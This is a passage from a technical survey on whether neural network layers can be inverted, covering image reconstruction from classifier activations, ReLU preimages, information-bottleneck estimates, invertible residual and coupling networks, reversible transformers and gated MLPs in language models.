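Even the 1,000 final scores preserved colours and the rough positions of objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate, the green one as a Granny Smith apple and the blue one as a croquet ball, and the decoder recovered the right colour each time. The recovery depended more on the 995 lower scores than on the five highest.

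To find out how much of the loss comes from the architecture, they also trained AlexNet's own weights together with the decoder as an autoencoder, with reconstruction as the only goal. The autoencoder had the same ReLUs, pooling steps and layer sizes as before, but it recovered images from the higher layers much more accurately, and almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Most of the loss at that depth therefore comes from training for classification rather than from the architecture. Training may cause some of this loss through ReLU, by producing weights that make the pre-activations for irrelevant details negative.

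The autoencoder still had a fairly high error at the first layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute this to max-pooling and to the first layer's filters moving across the image four pixels at a time. The error was much lower without these four-pixel steps.

In another test, they replaced every positive activation in the first fully connected layer with the same number, so that the decoder received only the pattern of active and inactive neurons. The reconstructions hardly changed. This replacement would severely hinder exact recovery, because each active neuron would give only an inequality instead of an equation. The pattern contains at most 4,096 bits, while an uncompressed photograph of AlexNet's input size has more than a million. The decoder can do well with so little information because it has learned what photographs look like. The result also depends on how the network was trained, since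 autoencoders were very sensitive to the same change.

A correct colour in a reconstruction may come from the decoder's training on photographs instead of the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on descriptors of greyscale images, which contain no information about colour. These decoders often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly, but sometimes used the wrong colour. The apple test avoids this problem because training on photographs alone would not lead a decoder to colour an apple blue.

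### Rebuilding images from the final scores

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recovered much sharper images from the final scores alone. Its generator turns the 1,000 scores and 120 random numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image. During training, a second network, the discriminator, checks whether the image looks real and fits the scores.

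Teterwak and colleagues tested the reconstruction method on two versions of ResNet-152, a classifier with 152 layers, and on Inception-V3, another convolutional network. At a glance, many reconstructions could pass for the original. They mostly preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, but not left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects or the number of similar objects, such as hockey players. The researchers suggest that orientation and position were lost because the training data included mirrored and shifted copies of each image with the same label. If so, the networks learned to ignore these details, and a different activation function would probably not have preserved them.

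One of the two ResNets was trained normally, and the other was trained adversarially, using images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Four people compared the two networks' reconstructions of 64 images and judged the adversarially trained network's closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The networks have the same architecture, so training must account for the difference. People judged the ordinary ResNet's reconstructions closer than Inception-V3's in only 52.7% of 256 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

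Sharp images are not necessarily more accurate than blurred ones. The discriminator rewards realistic details whether or not the scores determine them. For example, a red T-shirt was reconstructed as a purple one with a different design. A blurred patch would at least have shown that the design was uncertain.

### Counting active neurons in a trained layer

In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) examined a trained ReLU layer without using a decoder or a prior. Their network classified MNIST digits and had two hidden layers, with 3,500 and 784 neurons. For each test image, they counted the active neurons in the first layer and determined what kind of preimage the layer's output had.

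An image has 784 pixels, so exact recovery needs 784 independent equations. Behrmann and colleagues assumed that images with at least 784 active neurons had a single preimage. For images with 723 to 783 active neurons, some preimages were bounded regions and others were unbounded. Below 723, all were unbounded.

In the bounded cases, the inequalities from the inactive neurons limited the input in every direction that the equations left free. The resulting regions were so small that moving within them did not visibly change the image. Most points in the infinite preimages have pixel values that no image can have, so these preimages are less of a concern than their size suggests.

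Behrmann and colleagues chose 3,500 neurons so that roughly 784, or only 22%, were likely to be active. With random weights and zero biases, about half (1,750) would be active, more than twice the number needed for recovery. So at about 4.5 outputs per input, a random layer would easily determine a typical image, but the trained layer sometimes failed to. Guarantees for random layers can therefore overstate how well trained layers preserve their inputs.

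They also showed that a trained layer can produce the same activations for images that look like different digits. In a second network, with only 100 neurons per layer, they looked for test images that activated the fewest neurons in the first layer. They took one of these, a 3, and used linear programming to search the preimage of its activations for images that overlapped as much as possible with a digit from another class, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. This produced one image that looked like a 6 and another that looked like a 4. Both had exactly the same first-layer activations as the 3, so no later layer could distinguish the three.

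ReLU only partly explains this result, because a sigmoid layer with 100 neurons and 784 inputs would also give many different images the same output. ReLU makes such collisions easier to find because each inactive neuron constrains the input with an inequality instead of an equation.

### Small singular values

Even when enough neurons are active, recovery can magnify errors. As long as the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network is linear apart from constant terms, so a single matrix describes how small changes to the input affect its output. Behrmann and colleagues used the singular values of this matrix to see how stable recovery is near a particular image.

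ReLU can make recovery much less stable by switching off a single neuron. For example, a layer with weight rows (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1) has a smallest singular value of about 1. If the third neuron is inactive, the remaining rows are nearly parallel and the smallest singular value falls to about 0.007. Recovery can then magnify an error about 140-fold.

They looked for this effect in two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images. In the wider network, ReLU lowered the singular values only slightly in the two layers they compared. For one test image, the fourth layer had 5,120 active neurons, well above the image's 3,072 pixel values, so many similar rows remained to replace the missing ones. ReLU had a stronger effect in the second layer of the thinner network, which had fewer spare rows.

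Depth affected recovery more than a single ReLU did. Over the first five layers of the wider network, the largest singular value grew while the small ones shrank considerably, making recovery increasingly ill-conditioned. The sixth layer reduced the image size and had far fewer nonzero singular values. Recovering the remaining directions would be more stable, but the information in the other directions was lost.

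Behrmann and colleagues expect a similar trade-off from injective activation functions such as leaky ReLU, which keep directions that ReLU would remove but make them hard to recover accurately. They note that even a classifier built to lose no information before its last layer had a very unstable inverse. Their own networks had no pooling, normalisation or skip connections, and their analysis covers only small changes to each image.

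### Does training move a layer towards injectivity?

Training changes the biases as well as the weights, and higher biases keep more neurons active. In *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction*, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2023) followed one ReLU layer through training to see how these changes affect its injectivity.

Their test scales each row of weights to length 1 and treats it as a point on a sphere. Joining neighbouring points gives a solid with flat faces. If the origin lies inside the solid, the rows at the corners of each face span the input space, and every input points towards some face. The layer is injective on a ball if, for every input in the ball, the neurons at the corners of that input's face have pre-activations of at least zero. This condition gives a minimum bias for each neuron, which is 0.5 for the three rows at 120 degrees, as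 before, and 0 for the 12 corners of a regular icosahedron.

Haider and colleagues trained small networks on the Iris data, which contain four measurements per flower for three species. They tested ReLU layers of 10, 20, 60 and 100 neurons and averaged ten runs for each width. During training, the average bias rose at all four widths, most in the narrow layers, while the average minimum hardly changed. The share of neurons that met their minimum therefore increased, again mostly in the narrow layers. The wide layers started with a higher share and reached the lowest validation loss.

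Haider and colleagues favour the interpretation that training makes up for a shortage of active neurons by raising the biases. The evidence is indirect. The test guarantees injectivity only if every neuron meets its minimum, so an increase in the share of neurons that do, say from 40% to 70%, does not guarantee it. A layer can also be injective without passing the test.

By contrast, the digit network of Behrmann and colleagues had far fewer active neurons after training than it would have with random weights. The two experiments differ in data, size and training method, and Haider and colleagues found that such choices strongly affect the behaviour. Their test is hard to apply to large layers because finding the faces of the solid takes a great deal of computation as the number of inputs grows.

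### Why tanh networks seemed to lose more than ReLU networks

A well-known series of experiments seemed to show that tanh networks keep less information about their inputs than ReLU networks, even though tanh is injective and ReLU is not.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained tanh networks with layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The 4,096 equally likely input patterns had an entropy of 12 bits. To estimate how much of this each layer kept, they sorted every activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and calculated the mutual information between the bins and the input. The estimate rose early in training and then fell slowly for most of it. They called the fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of training, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do well on new data.

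Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replied in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). They repeated the experiment and found the same fall with tanh, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimate only rose. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different estimation method.

This is a result of the binning. The top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains tanh(z) for every z above about 1.68. As training makes the weights larger, more pre-activations lie above 1.68 or below −1.68, and their activations fall into the top or bottom bin. The estimate treats all the activations in a bin as identical, so it goes down even though they still differ.

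Saxe and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single neuron that multiplies a standard normal input by a weight. The estimates below use their 30 bins, with ReLU's activations sorted into bins of the same width.

| Weight | Estimated information with tanh | Estimated information with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |

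With a weight of 100, almost all the tanh activations fall in the two outer bins, which indicate little more than the sign of the input. In exact arithmetic, the unbinned activation would still determine the input. ReLU turns every negative input into zero whatever the weight, but its estimate keeps rising because a larger weight spreads the positive activations over more bins.

Tanh can lose information through rounding. With a weight of 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the activation to exactly −1 or 1 for about 93% of the inputs.

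Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the true mutual information could not have fallen. With almost any weights, a tanh network maps 4,096 different inputs to 4,096 different lists of activations, even in a layer with two neurons, so the mutual information is 12 bits throughout training. When the researchers made the bins narrower, their estimates approached 12 bits.

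They found that the estimates track clustering, in which inputs from the same class produce increasingly similar activations. To measure its effect, they added a little random noise to every activation, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it change during training. The mutual information fell when the clusters tightened. A penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and at length 1 prevented most of the clustering, and the compression disappeared. Accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it, so compression was not necessary for good performance.

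Clustering limits recovery even when the activation function is injective. If two inputs have activations that differ by 0.001 and the noise is 0.005, nobody can reliably tell the inputs apart. ReLU networks showed almost no compression in the same test, because their activations gathered at zero but also spread out along the positive axis. Activations can also cluster without saturation, since a network with no activation function and a small leaky ReLU network both showed compression.

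Saxe and colleagues also found that tanh networks still compressed when training used all the examples at every step, which removes the randomness. The networks also compressed when they overfitted, doing worse on new data than on the training data. In another experiment, a linear network received 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but its information about all the inputs together showed no such fall. A network can therefore discard irrelevant details without a fall in the total.

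Later estimates did not settle whether a compression phase is common. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that compression can occur without saturating activation functions, and that the amount depends on the function. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several other reports of compression, including one in a convolutional ReLU network trained on MNIST. But *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase after the initial fitting in an MNIST classifier. These results depend on how far apart two activations must be for a method to treat them as different, so they are weak evidence about whether earlier layers can be recovered exactly.

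Goldfeld and colleagues made a simpler measurement that bears more directly on injectivity. They took a convolutional tanh network with max-pooling and kept only the sign of each activation. Nearly all of 10,000 MNIST images still had a unique sign pattern in every hidden layer, both before and after training, so neither saturation nor pooling merged many real digits. Recovering the images could still be hard, since the MD5 hashes of 10,000 images would also be different.

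### ReLU simplifies the shape of data faster

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, compared how activation functions change the shape of the data. They used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, holes and enclosed voids of a shape. A solid ball and a solid ring each have one piece, but only the ring has a hole.

In more than 10,000 experiments, researchers trained networks to separate two classes almost perfectly and estimated the Betti numbers of each class after every layer. The numbers nearly always fell to those of a solid ball. In one ReLU network with three neurons per layer, a class of five separate discs had become four pieces by the third layer, two by the sixth and one by the seventh. ReLU simplified the data faster than leaky ReLU, and tanh was the slowest.

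This fits the proofs in one respect, since a continuous, injective function cannot change the Betti numbers of a closed and bounded set. If the Betti numbers truly fall, some different inputs must have been mapped to the same point. ReLU can cause this by collapsing a complicated part of the data to a single point, if all the pre-activations there are negative. Tanh cannot do this in exact arithmetic, and Naitzat and colleagues attribute the slower simplification in tanh networks to rounding.

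Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Leaky ReLU is also injective and doesn't saturate, yet it simplified the data faster than tanh. Weight matrices with a null space can merge pieces with any activation function. The estimates may also be misleading, because estimating Betti numbers from a sample of points requires a distance below which two points count as connected. Two pieces that a layer squeezes close together can therefore count as one, just as different activations can share a bin.

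Betti numbers are also a poor measure of how much of an input we can recover. If a layer shrinks a disc to a point, it destroys all information about positions within the disc, but the Betti numbers stay the same.

*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) compares topology with reconstruction more directly. In predictive coding networks, each layer learns by predicting the activations of a neighbouring layer. Smaller networks simplified the topology of synthetic data earlier than larger ones. The rank correlation between size and timing was similar for all three activation functions, ranging from 0.72 with tanh to 0.79 with leaky ReLU. Extra size delayed simplification about twice as much with ReLU as with tanh or leaky ReLU. Networks that simplified earlier also had worse reconstruction, but size may explain both, since a small network has less room to store its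 input.

### How well the measurements fit the proofs

The proofs correctly predict how many active neurons a trained layer needs for exact recovery, but not how many it will have, because that depends on training. The network with 3,500 neurons had less than half the active neurons expected from random weights, while the narrow Iris layers became more active during training.

Proofs of injectivity are not a reliable guide to the quality of reconstructed images. An injective layer must give different outputs for any two different inputs, but a decoder only has to distinguish between plausible photographs, so it can recover recognisable images from layers that cannot be injective. Conversely, an injective tanh layer can be useless for recovery if rounding or noise is larger than the differences between its activations for different inputs.

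It is still unclear how much of an image ReLU itself removes in a trained classifier. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed that a network with ReLU can preserve far more than AlexNet does when it is trained for a different goal. Saxe et al. and Naitzat et al. changed the activation function but did not try to recover the inputs. A direct test would be to train the same classifier with ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh, train a decoder for each layer, and compare the pixel errors at equal classification accuracy.

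## Skip connections and networks built to be invertible

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x), where f is usually two or three ordinary layers. ResNet-152, one of the classifiers that Teterwak and colleagues tested, consists mostly of such blocks, and so do transformers. The sum can be invertible even when f is not, and an invertible f does not guarantee an invertible sum.

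### Repairing and breaking invertibility

For a single number x, x + ReLU(x) equals 2x if x is positive and x otherwise. The output always increases with x, so we can recover x by halving positive outputs and leaving the rest unchanged. ReLU alone turns both −3 and −7 into 0, but the skip connection adds the original values back, so the outputs are still −3 and −7.

The function x − 2·ReLU(x) is x for negative inputs and −x for positive ones, so it equals −|x|. It gives −3 for both 3 and −3, so it is not invertible. The function x + c·ReLU(x) has slope 1 + c on the positive side and is invertible when c is greater than −1.

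Adding a skip connection can also make an injective function non-injective. The function −8·sigmoid(x) is injective, but x − 8·sigmoid(x) equals −4 at x = 0 and at x ≈ ±3.83. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so x − 8·sigmoid(x) has slope −1 there and a slope close to 1 far from zero. It rises until x ≈ −1.76, falls until x ≈ 1.76 and then rises again. With a factor of 4 or less instead of 8, it would always rise.

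Two inputs produce the same output exactly when the change in f cancels the change in x. Knowing whether the activation function is injective is not enough to tell whether this happens, because the size and sign of the weights also matter.

The skip connection also prevents us from undoing the block one operation at a time. We would need the value of f(x) to do that, but the output is only the sum x + f(x). If the sum is 6, the two parts could be 5 and 1 or 2 and 4. Subtracting x would isolate f(x), but x is what we are looking for, so we have to solve for both parts at once.

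### A sufficient condition

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) proves that x + f(x) is invertible if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1.

If two inputs are a distance d apart, their values of f are at most Ld apart, so the block's outputs are at least (1 − L)d apart. This distance is positive because L < 1, so the block is injective. The same bound means that the inverse magnifies errors by at most 1/(1 − L), which is 2 for L = 0.5 and 10 for L = 0.9.

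To see that every output y has an input, rewrite y = x + f(x) as x = y − f(x) and use the right-hand side to improve a guess:

x ← y − f(x).

Each step moves the guess by at most L times as much as the step before, so the guesses converge to a solution of the equation by the Banach fixed-point theorem. For example, if f is the sigmoid and y = 1, starting from 1 gives 0.269, 0.433, 0.393 and 0.403, and converges to about 0.401.

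Each step also multiplies the error by at most L. A millionfold reduction takes at most 20 steps at L = 0.5, about 131 at L = 0.9 and about 1,375 at L = 0.99. To invert a stack of blocks, we run the iteration for the last block first and work backwards.

The function f can contain ReLU, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. *The sampling complexity of learning invertible residual neural networks* (2024) builds its invertible blocks from ReLU. SiLU needs a small correction because its slope reaches about 1.1. *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026) divides the weights before each SiLU by that factor and inverts each block in at most 50 steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, LipSwish, which is a rescaled SiLU with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The same condition also works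 for functions of a single number, and *Fourier-Invertible Neural Encoder (FINE) for Homogeneous Flows* (2025) uses it to make a learned activation function invertible.

### Invertible blocks that violate the condition

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Behrmann and colleagues point out. The function x + 100·ReLU(x) is invertible although L is 100. A more general example is x + f(x) with f(x) = WᵀReLU(Wx), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the angle between a change in x and the resulting change in f(x) is at most 90 degrees. The outputs of x + f(x) are therefore at least as far apart as the inputs, however large the weights are, and the inverse does not magnify errors.

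The iteration can fail even when an inverse exists. For x + ReLU(x), where L is exactly 1, the output 2 comes from the input 1. If the first guess is 2, the guesses alternate between 2 and 0 forever. Averaging each new guess with the previous one gives 1 in one step.

*Invertible Residual Networks* trained ordinary ResNets without limiting L and tried to invert them with 100 iterations per block. This recovered nearly exact images from the networks trained on MNIST but failed completely on those trained on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the CIFAR-10 networks are not invertible, and notes that about two thirds of their layers had singular values well above 1. But x + 3·ReLU(x) is invertible even though it also has a large L and the iteration fails on it. The experiment therefore shows that the iteration does not invert the CIFAR-10 networks, but it does not show that two images produce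 the same output.

### Splitting the vector in two

Another construction avoids both the condition on L and the iteration. It splits the input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and updates each from the other:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁).

To undo this, we reverse the order:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)

x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂).

Each output is still a sum of two parts, but now we can compute one part and subtract it. We know y₁, so we can subtract G(y₁) from y₂ to get x₂, then subtract F(x₂) from y₁ to get x₁. For example, let F be ReLU and G be −2·ReLU, the function that made the single-number block fail. The input (1, 4) gives y₁ = 1 + 4 = 5 and y₂ = 4 − 10 = −6. To invert the block, we compute x₂ = −6 + 10 = 4 and then x₁ = 5 − 4 = 1.

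F and G are only ever run forwards, so they can lose any amount of information. Even MD5, the hash function that the solvers in the Jane Street puzzle could not invert, could serve as F. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, note the similarity to Feistel ciphers, encryption methods that use the same trick. However, these coupling layers restrict the architecture. Each half can change only through a term computed from the other half, and the number of activations has to stay the same from layer to layer.

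### Does classification require losing information?

i-RevNet is a convolutional classifier made of coupling layers. It followed RevNet, an earlier network that had coupling layers but also max-pooling. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the pooling with a rearrangement that turns each 2 × 2 square of values into four separate channels, which shrinks the image without discarding anything. F consists of three convolutions, each with a ReLU before it. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that each network misclassified.

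| Network | Invertible up to the final steps | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | no | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, input widened with zeros | yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, constant width | yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

Running the constant-width network backwards from its last convolutional layer recovered the test images with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the precision limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

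i-RevNets show that a network can classify ImageNet well without discarding information in its hidden layers. This contradicts the idea, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby favoured, that compression explains why deep networks work. Discarding information may still be useful. The i-RevNet that matched the ResNet had seven times as many parameters, and the one of similar size was two percentage points worse, although Jacobsen and colleagues did little tuning.

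The complete i-RevNet classifier still loses information. After the last invertible layer, it averages over 49 image positions, which reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072, and then applies a ReLU and computes 1,000 scores. *PIE* (2021), a paper on networks that compress their input, also states that i-RevNet is invertible only up to its last layer.

Even before that, training reduces most variation in the input to very small differences in the activations. For a typical image, the largest 1,000 singular values of the network account for 80% of the sum of all the squared singular values, and the largest 10,000 for 97%. Small changes to the image in most of the other directions hardly affect the last layer. The inverse worked because it started from activations stored at full precision. Adding a little noise to them could make the recovered image very inaccurate.

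Behrmann and colleagues reached a similar result on smaller images by limiting L. Their network, i-ResNet, has three convolutions in each block, and they scaled each convolution so that its largest singular value was at most about c. L is then at most c³. A stricter limit speeds up the inversion but raises the classification error, as the table shows.

| Limit c | Bound on L | Steps for a millionfold error reduction | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
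|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | no guarantee | 6.69% | 23.97% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 44 | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 13 | 6.93% | 25.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 7 | 8.71% | 29.45% |

Guaranteeing invertibility with c = 0.9 raised the error on CIFAR-10 by only 0.09 percentage points. A standard 164-layer ResNet had a lower error (5.50%), but so did a comparable i-RevNet (5.6%), which is also invertible, so invertibility was not the main reason for the gap.

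Reconstructed images looked perfect after 5 to 20 steps per block. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) likewise found 10 to 20 steps enough in most cases, though its experiments usually used 50 to 100. In theory, deep networks could do much worse. At L = 0.729, each inverse block can magnify errors by a factor of up to 3.7, or about 470,000 over ten blocks. The trained networks evidently stayed far from this worst case.

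### Exact inverses that fail on a computer

Many invertible networks use a coupling layer that also multiplies:

y₂ = x₂·s(x₁) + t(x₁),

where s is never zero and x₁ passes through unchanged. This is an affine coupling layer, while a layer that only adds is an additive one. The inverse subtracts t(x₁) and divides by s(x₁), so it magnifies errors whenever s(x₁) is small.

In their paper on exploding inverses, Behrmann and colleagues prove that the inverse of an additive layer can magnify errors only up to a fixed limit, as long as the added function has a finite Lipschitz constant. Affine layers have no such limit over the whole input space, because the effect of x₁ on y₂ is multiplied by x₂, which can be arbitrarily large.

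They then trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10. The additive classifier reached 89.7% accuracy and stayed invertible, with a reconstruction error of 0.043. The affine classifier reached 89.1%, but its smallest singular value fell to about 2 × 10⁻¹², and the numbers overflowed when it was run backwards. Ordinary classification training does not penalize this instability, because accuracy does not depend on the inverse.

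A penalty on large stretching in either direction solved the problem. With it, the affine network had an accuracy of 89.5% and a reconstruction error of about 0.001, and training took 1.26 times as much computation. But the penalty acts only near the training data, which may not be enough if the inputs can be of any kind. A version of Glow, an image generator with affine layers, was trained on CIFAR-10 and reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost exactly, but the inversion overflowed for 37% of texture images and for every image of random noise. Residual Flow, a generator based on blocks with L below 1, never overflowed, but its average error on CIFAR-10 images was 0.029, compared with 0.00006 for Glow.

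Additive layers can be inverted without rounding errors. Floating-point addition can round away small numbers, but if a program stores every activation as a whole number of tiny units and rounds F(x₂) to the same units, then adding and subtracting F(x₂) is exact. This works however unstable the network is, provided that no number overflows and F returns the same value both times. Multiplication is harder because it can produce digits smaller than one unit, which the program has to store separately.

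### Reversible transformers

Most work on reversible transformers aims to save memory. Training normally stores the activations of every layer, but a reversible network can recompute them from the last layer, so the memory for activations barely grows with depth. In *Reversible Vision Transformers*, Mangalam, Fan and colleagues (2023) reduced memory use by up to 15.5 times at about the same accuracy. Recomputing takes extra time, but the memory savings more than offset this in deeper models, which trained up to 2.3 times as fast.

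Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to language models. In one of their designs, the midpoint method, each hidden state depends on the previous two:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ₋₁ + 2h·f(xₖ),

where f is a whole transformer block and h is a fixed step size. Subtracting 2h·f(xₖ) from xₖ₊₁ gives back xₖ₋₁. As with coupling layers, f only runs forwards. However, going back requires two neighbouring hidden states, and one alone is not enough.

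Gal and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and compared them with ordinary ones. A variant of the midpoint method had a slightly higher validation loss than the ordinary model at the small size (2.915 against 2.902) and a lower one at the large size (2.618 against 2.699). Their models could be trained on about ten times as many examples at once in the same memory.

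The midpoint method is exactly reversible in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can still grow. Suppose x is a single number and 2h·f(x) = 0.5x. The formula then has one solution that grows by a factor of 1.28 per layer and another that shrinks by the same factor while changing sign. Going backwards, the second solution grows instead, so any error in it becomes about 240,000 times larger over 50 layers. Gal and colleagues show that errors stay bounded in both directions only for special choices of f, and describe such networks as marginally stable.

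They also convert existing models. An ordinary block computes xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + f(xₖ₋₁), and they estimate xₖ₋₁ as xₖ − f(xₖ), which is a single step of the fixed-point iteration. They build a reversible network around this estimate and train it to imitate the original model. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 50.4% on a broad knowledge test before conversion and 49.0% after. The estimate is good if f changes little between xₖ₋₁ and xₖ, but it "falls apart" in their analysis when the norm of the update matrix exceeds 1. The converted model is a new network with similar outputs, so its reversibility is not evidence that the original can be inverted.

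In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) used a midpoint design to train a language model with about 119 billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors. About 5% of the parameters are active for any one token. The result shows that reversible training is feasible at this size. It doesn't show how reversibility affects quality, because an ordinary version of the model, needed for comparison, would not have fitted in memory.

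Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RevFFN*, split the hidden state into halves, but the first half also appears inside its own update:

y₁ = x₁ + A(x₁, x₂),

where A is the attention step, which combines information from different positions in the text. This is no longer a pure coupling layer. Even with x₂ known, recovering x₁ means solving an equation of the form x + f(x) = y. The paper calls the block a bijection and reports that one fixed-point step makes the error smaller than rounding. Neither follows from the formula, since nothing in the design keeps L below 1, and one step reduces the error only by a factor of L. The method did work for training. It used 39.5 GB of memory instead of 65.4 GB and scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same knowledge test (66.7% against 66.1%). Fine-tuning can tolerate small errors in the recomputed activations, so this is weak evidence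 of accurate recovery.

Zhang, Lewis and Kleijn (2024), in *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures*, recover every bit of the activations. They round the activations to a fixed grid, much like the whole-number units for additive layers, and store a little extra information for each block to offset the rounding loss. Once trained, the model runs as a standard transformer apart from the rounding.

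### Networks with a built-in pseudoinverse

A network that reduces an image to a few scores cannot have an inverse, but it can have a function that takes an output and always returns an input that produces it. The layer-by-layer pseudoinverse does not guarantee this, as the counterexample to Rossen's condition showed. *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) guarantees it by changing the architecture.

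Their block is an affine coupling layer that throws away one part of its input. It splits x into x₀ and x₁, computes

y = x₀·s(x₁) + t(x₁)

with s always positive, and passes on only y. To go back, a second network r guesses the missing part from y, and the block solves for the rest:

x̂₁ = r(y)

x̂₀ = (y − t(x̂₁))/s(x̂₁).

Putting these values into the first formula gives y again, whatever estimate r outputs for the missing part. For example, if s is 1 and t(x₁) is x₁², the input (3, 2) gives 7. If r outputs 0, the block returns (7, 0), which also gives 7 but is not the original input.

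There are infinitely many valid answers, and the choice of r determines which one the network returns. For a single block, Ehrlich and colleagues choose the answer that minimises the combined length of y and x̂₁. For several blocks, they train r to minimise a corresponding length for the whole stack. *Generalized Inversion of Nonlinear Operators* (2021) instead minimises the length of the input alone. By that definition, ReLU is its own pseudoinverse, so it maps an output of 0 back to 0 even if the original input was −7. Both definitions agree with the ordinary pseudoinverse for a linear map with linearly independent rows.

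To test their method on photographs of faces, Ehrlich and colleagues trained such a network to predict 40 attributes, such as glasses or a hat. They then combined its pseudoinverse with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. Given only the 40 scores of an unseen photograph, the system produced a realistic face. Over 6,000 images, the network's predictions for the generated face matched the target on 92.5% of the attributes, and an independently trained classifier's predictions matched it on 87.9%.

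When they replaced r with a constant 0, the blocks still satisfied the equation exactly, but image generation failed, producing wrong colours, black images or noise. Even with a trained r, the generated face usually doesn't match any particular person. The 40 scores determine the attributes, and the diffusion model supplies everything else.

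## Why a transformer block is hard to undo

A language model such as GPT-3 or Qwen3 is a stack of transformer blocks. For each token (a word or part of a word), a block takes in a list of d numbers, the token's hidden state, and returns another list of the same length. In most current models it does this in two steps:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

z = y + MLP(Norm(y)).

Norm rescales each hidden state to a standard size. Attention combines information from different positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one wide hidden layer, processes each position separately. To undo the block, we have to recover y from z, then x from y.

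Each step in the block has a skip connection, so undoing it means solving x + f(x) = y for x, as with the residual blocks of image classifiers. Normalization, attention and the MLP all discard information, but the skip connection may preserve it. Most known results allow x to be any vector, although real text produces only a small subset of the possible vectors as hidden states.

### The gated MLP

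GPT-3's MLP is an ordinary GELU layer followed by a matrix. Most newer models use a gated MLP instead,

MLP(u) = D(SiLU(Wu) × Vu),

where u is the normalised hidden state and × multiplies two lists entry by entry. W and V each turn the d numbers into a longer list of m numbers, and D turns the m products back into d numbers.

Among open models released in 2025, Qwen3 uses SiLU in the gate and Google's Gemma 3 uses GELU. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a gate similar to SiLU but adds 1 to Vu before multiplying. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H has no gate and uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)².

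Each neuron in a gated layer computes two weighted sums, g from W and v from V, and outputs SiLU(g)·v. Different pairs of g and v can give the same output. For example, g = 2 and v = 1 give 1.762, and so do g = 1 and v = 2.41. The possible pairs for a given output form a curve, whereas an output of SiLU alone has at most two possible inputs.

A gated neuron also gives nearly the same output for u and −u when g is small. Reversing the sign of u reverses the signs of both g and v, so their product stays the same and only the sigmoid factor changes. The outputs for u and −u are g·v·sigmoid(g) and g·v·sigmoid(−g), which differ by a factor of e^g. If g is 0.001, the difference is about 0.1%, which bfloat16 usually rounds away. Normalisation prevents u from being short, but g is still small for any neuron whose row in W is nearly perpendicular to u. Adding 1 to v, as gpt-oss does, breaks the symmetry,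 because when g and v are both small the output is then about g/2, which changes sign with u.

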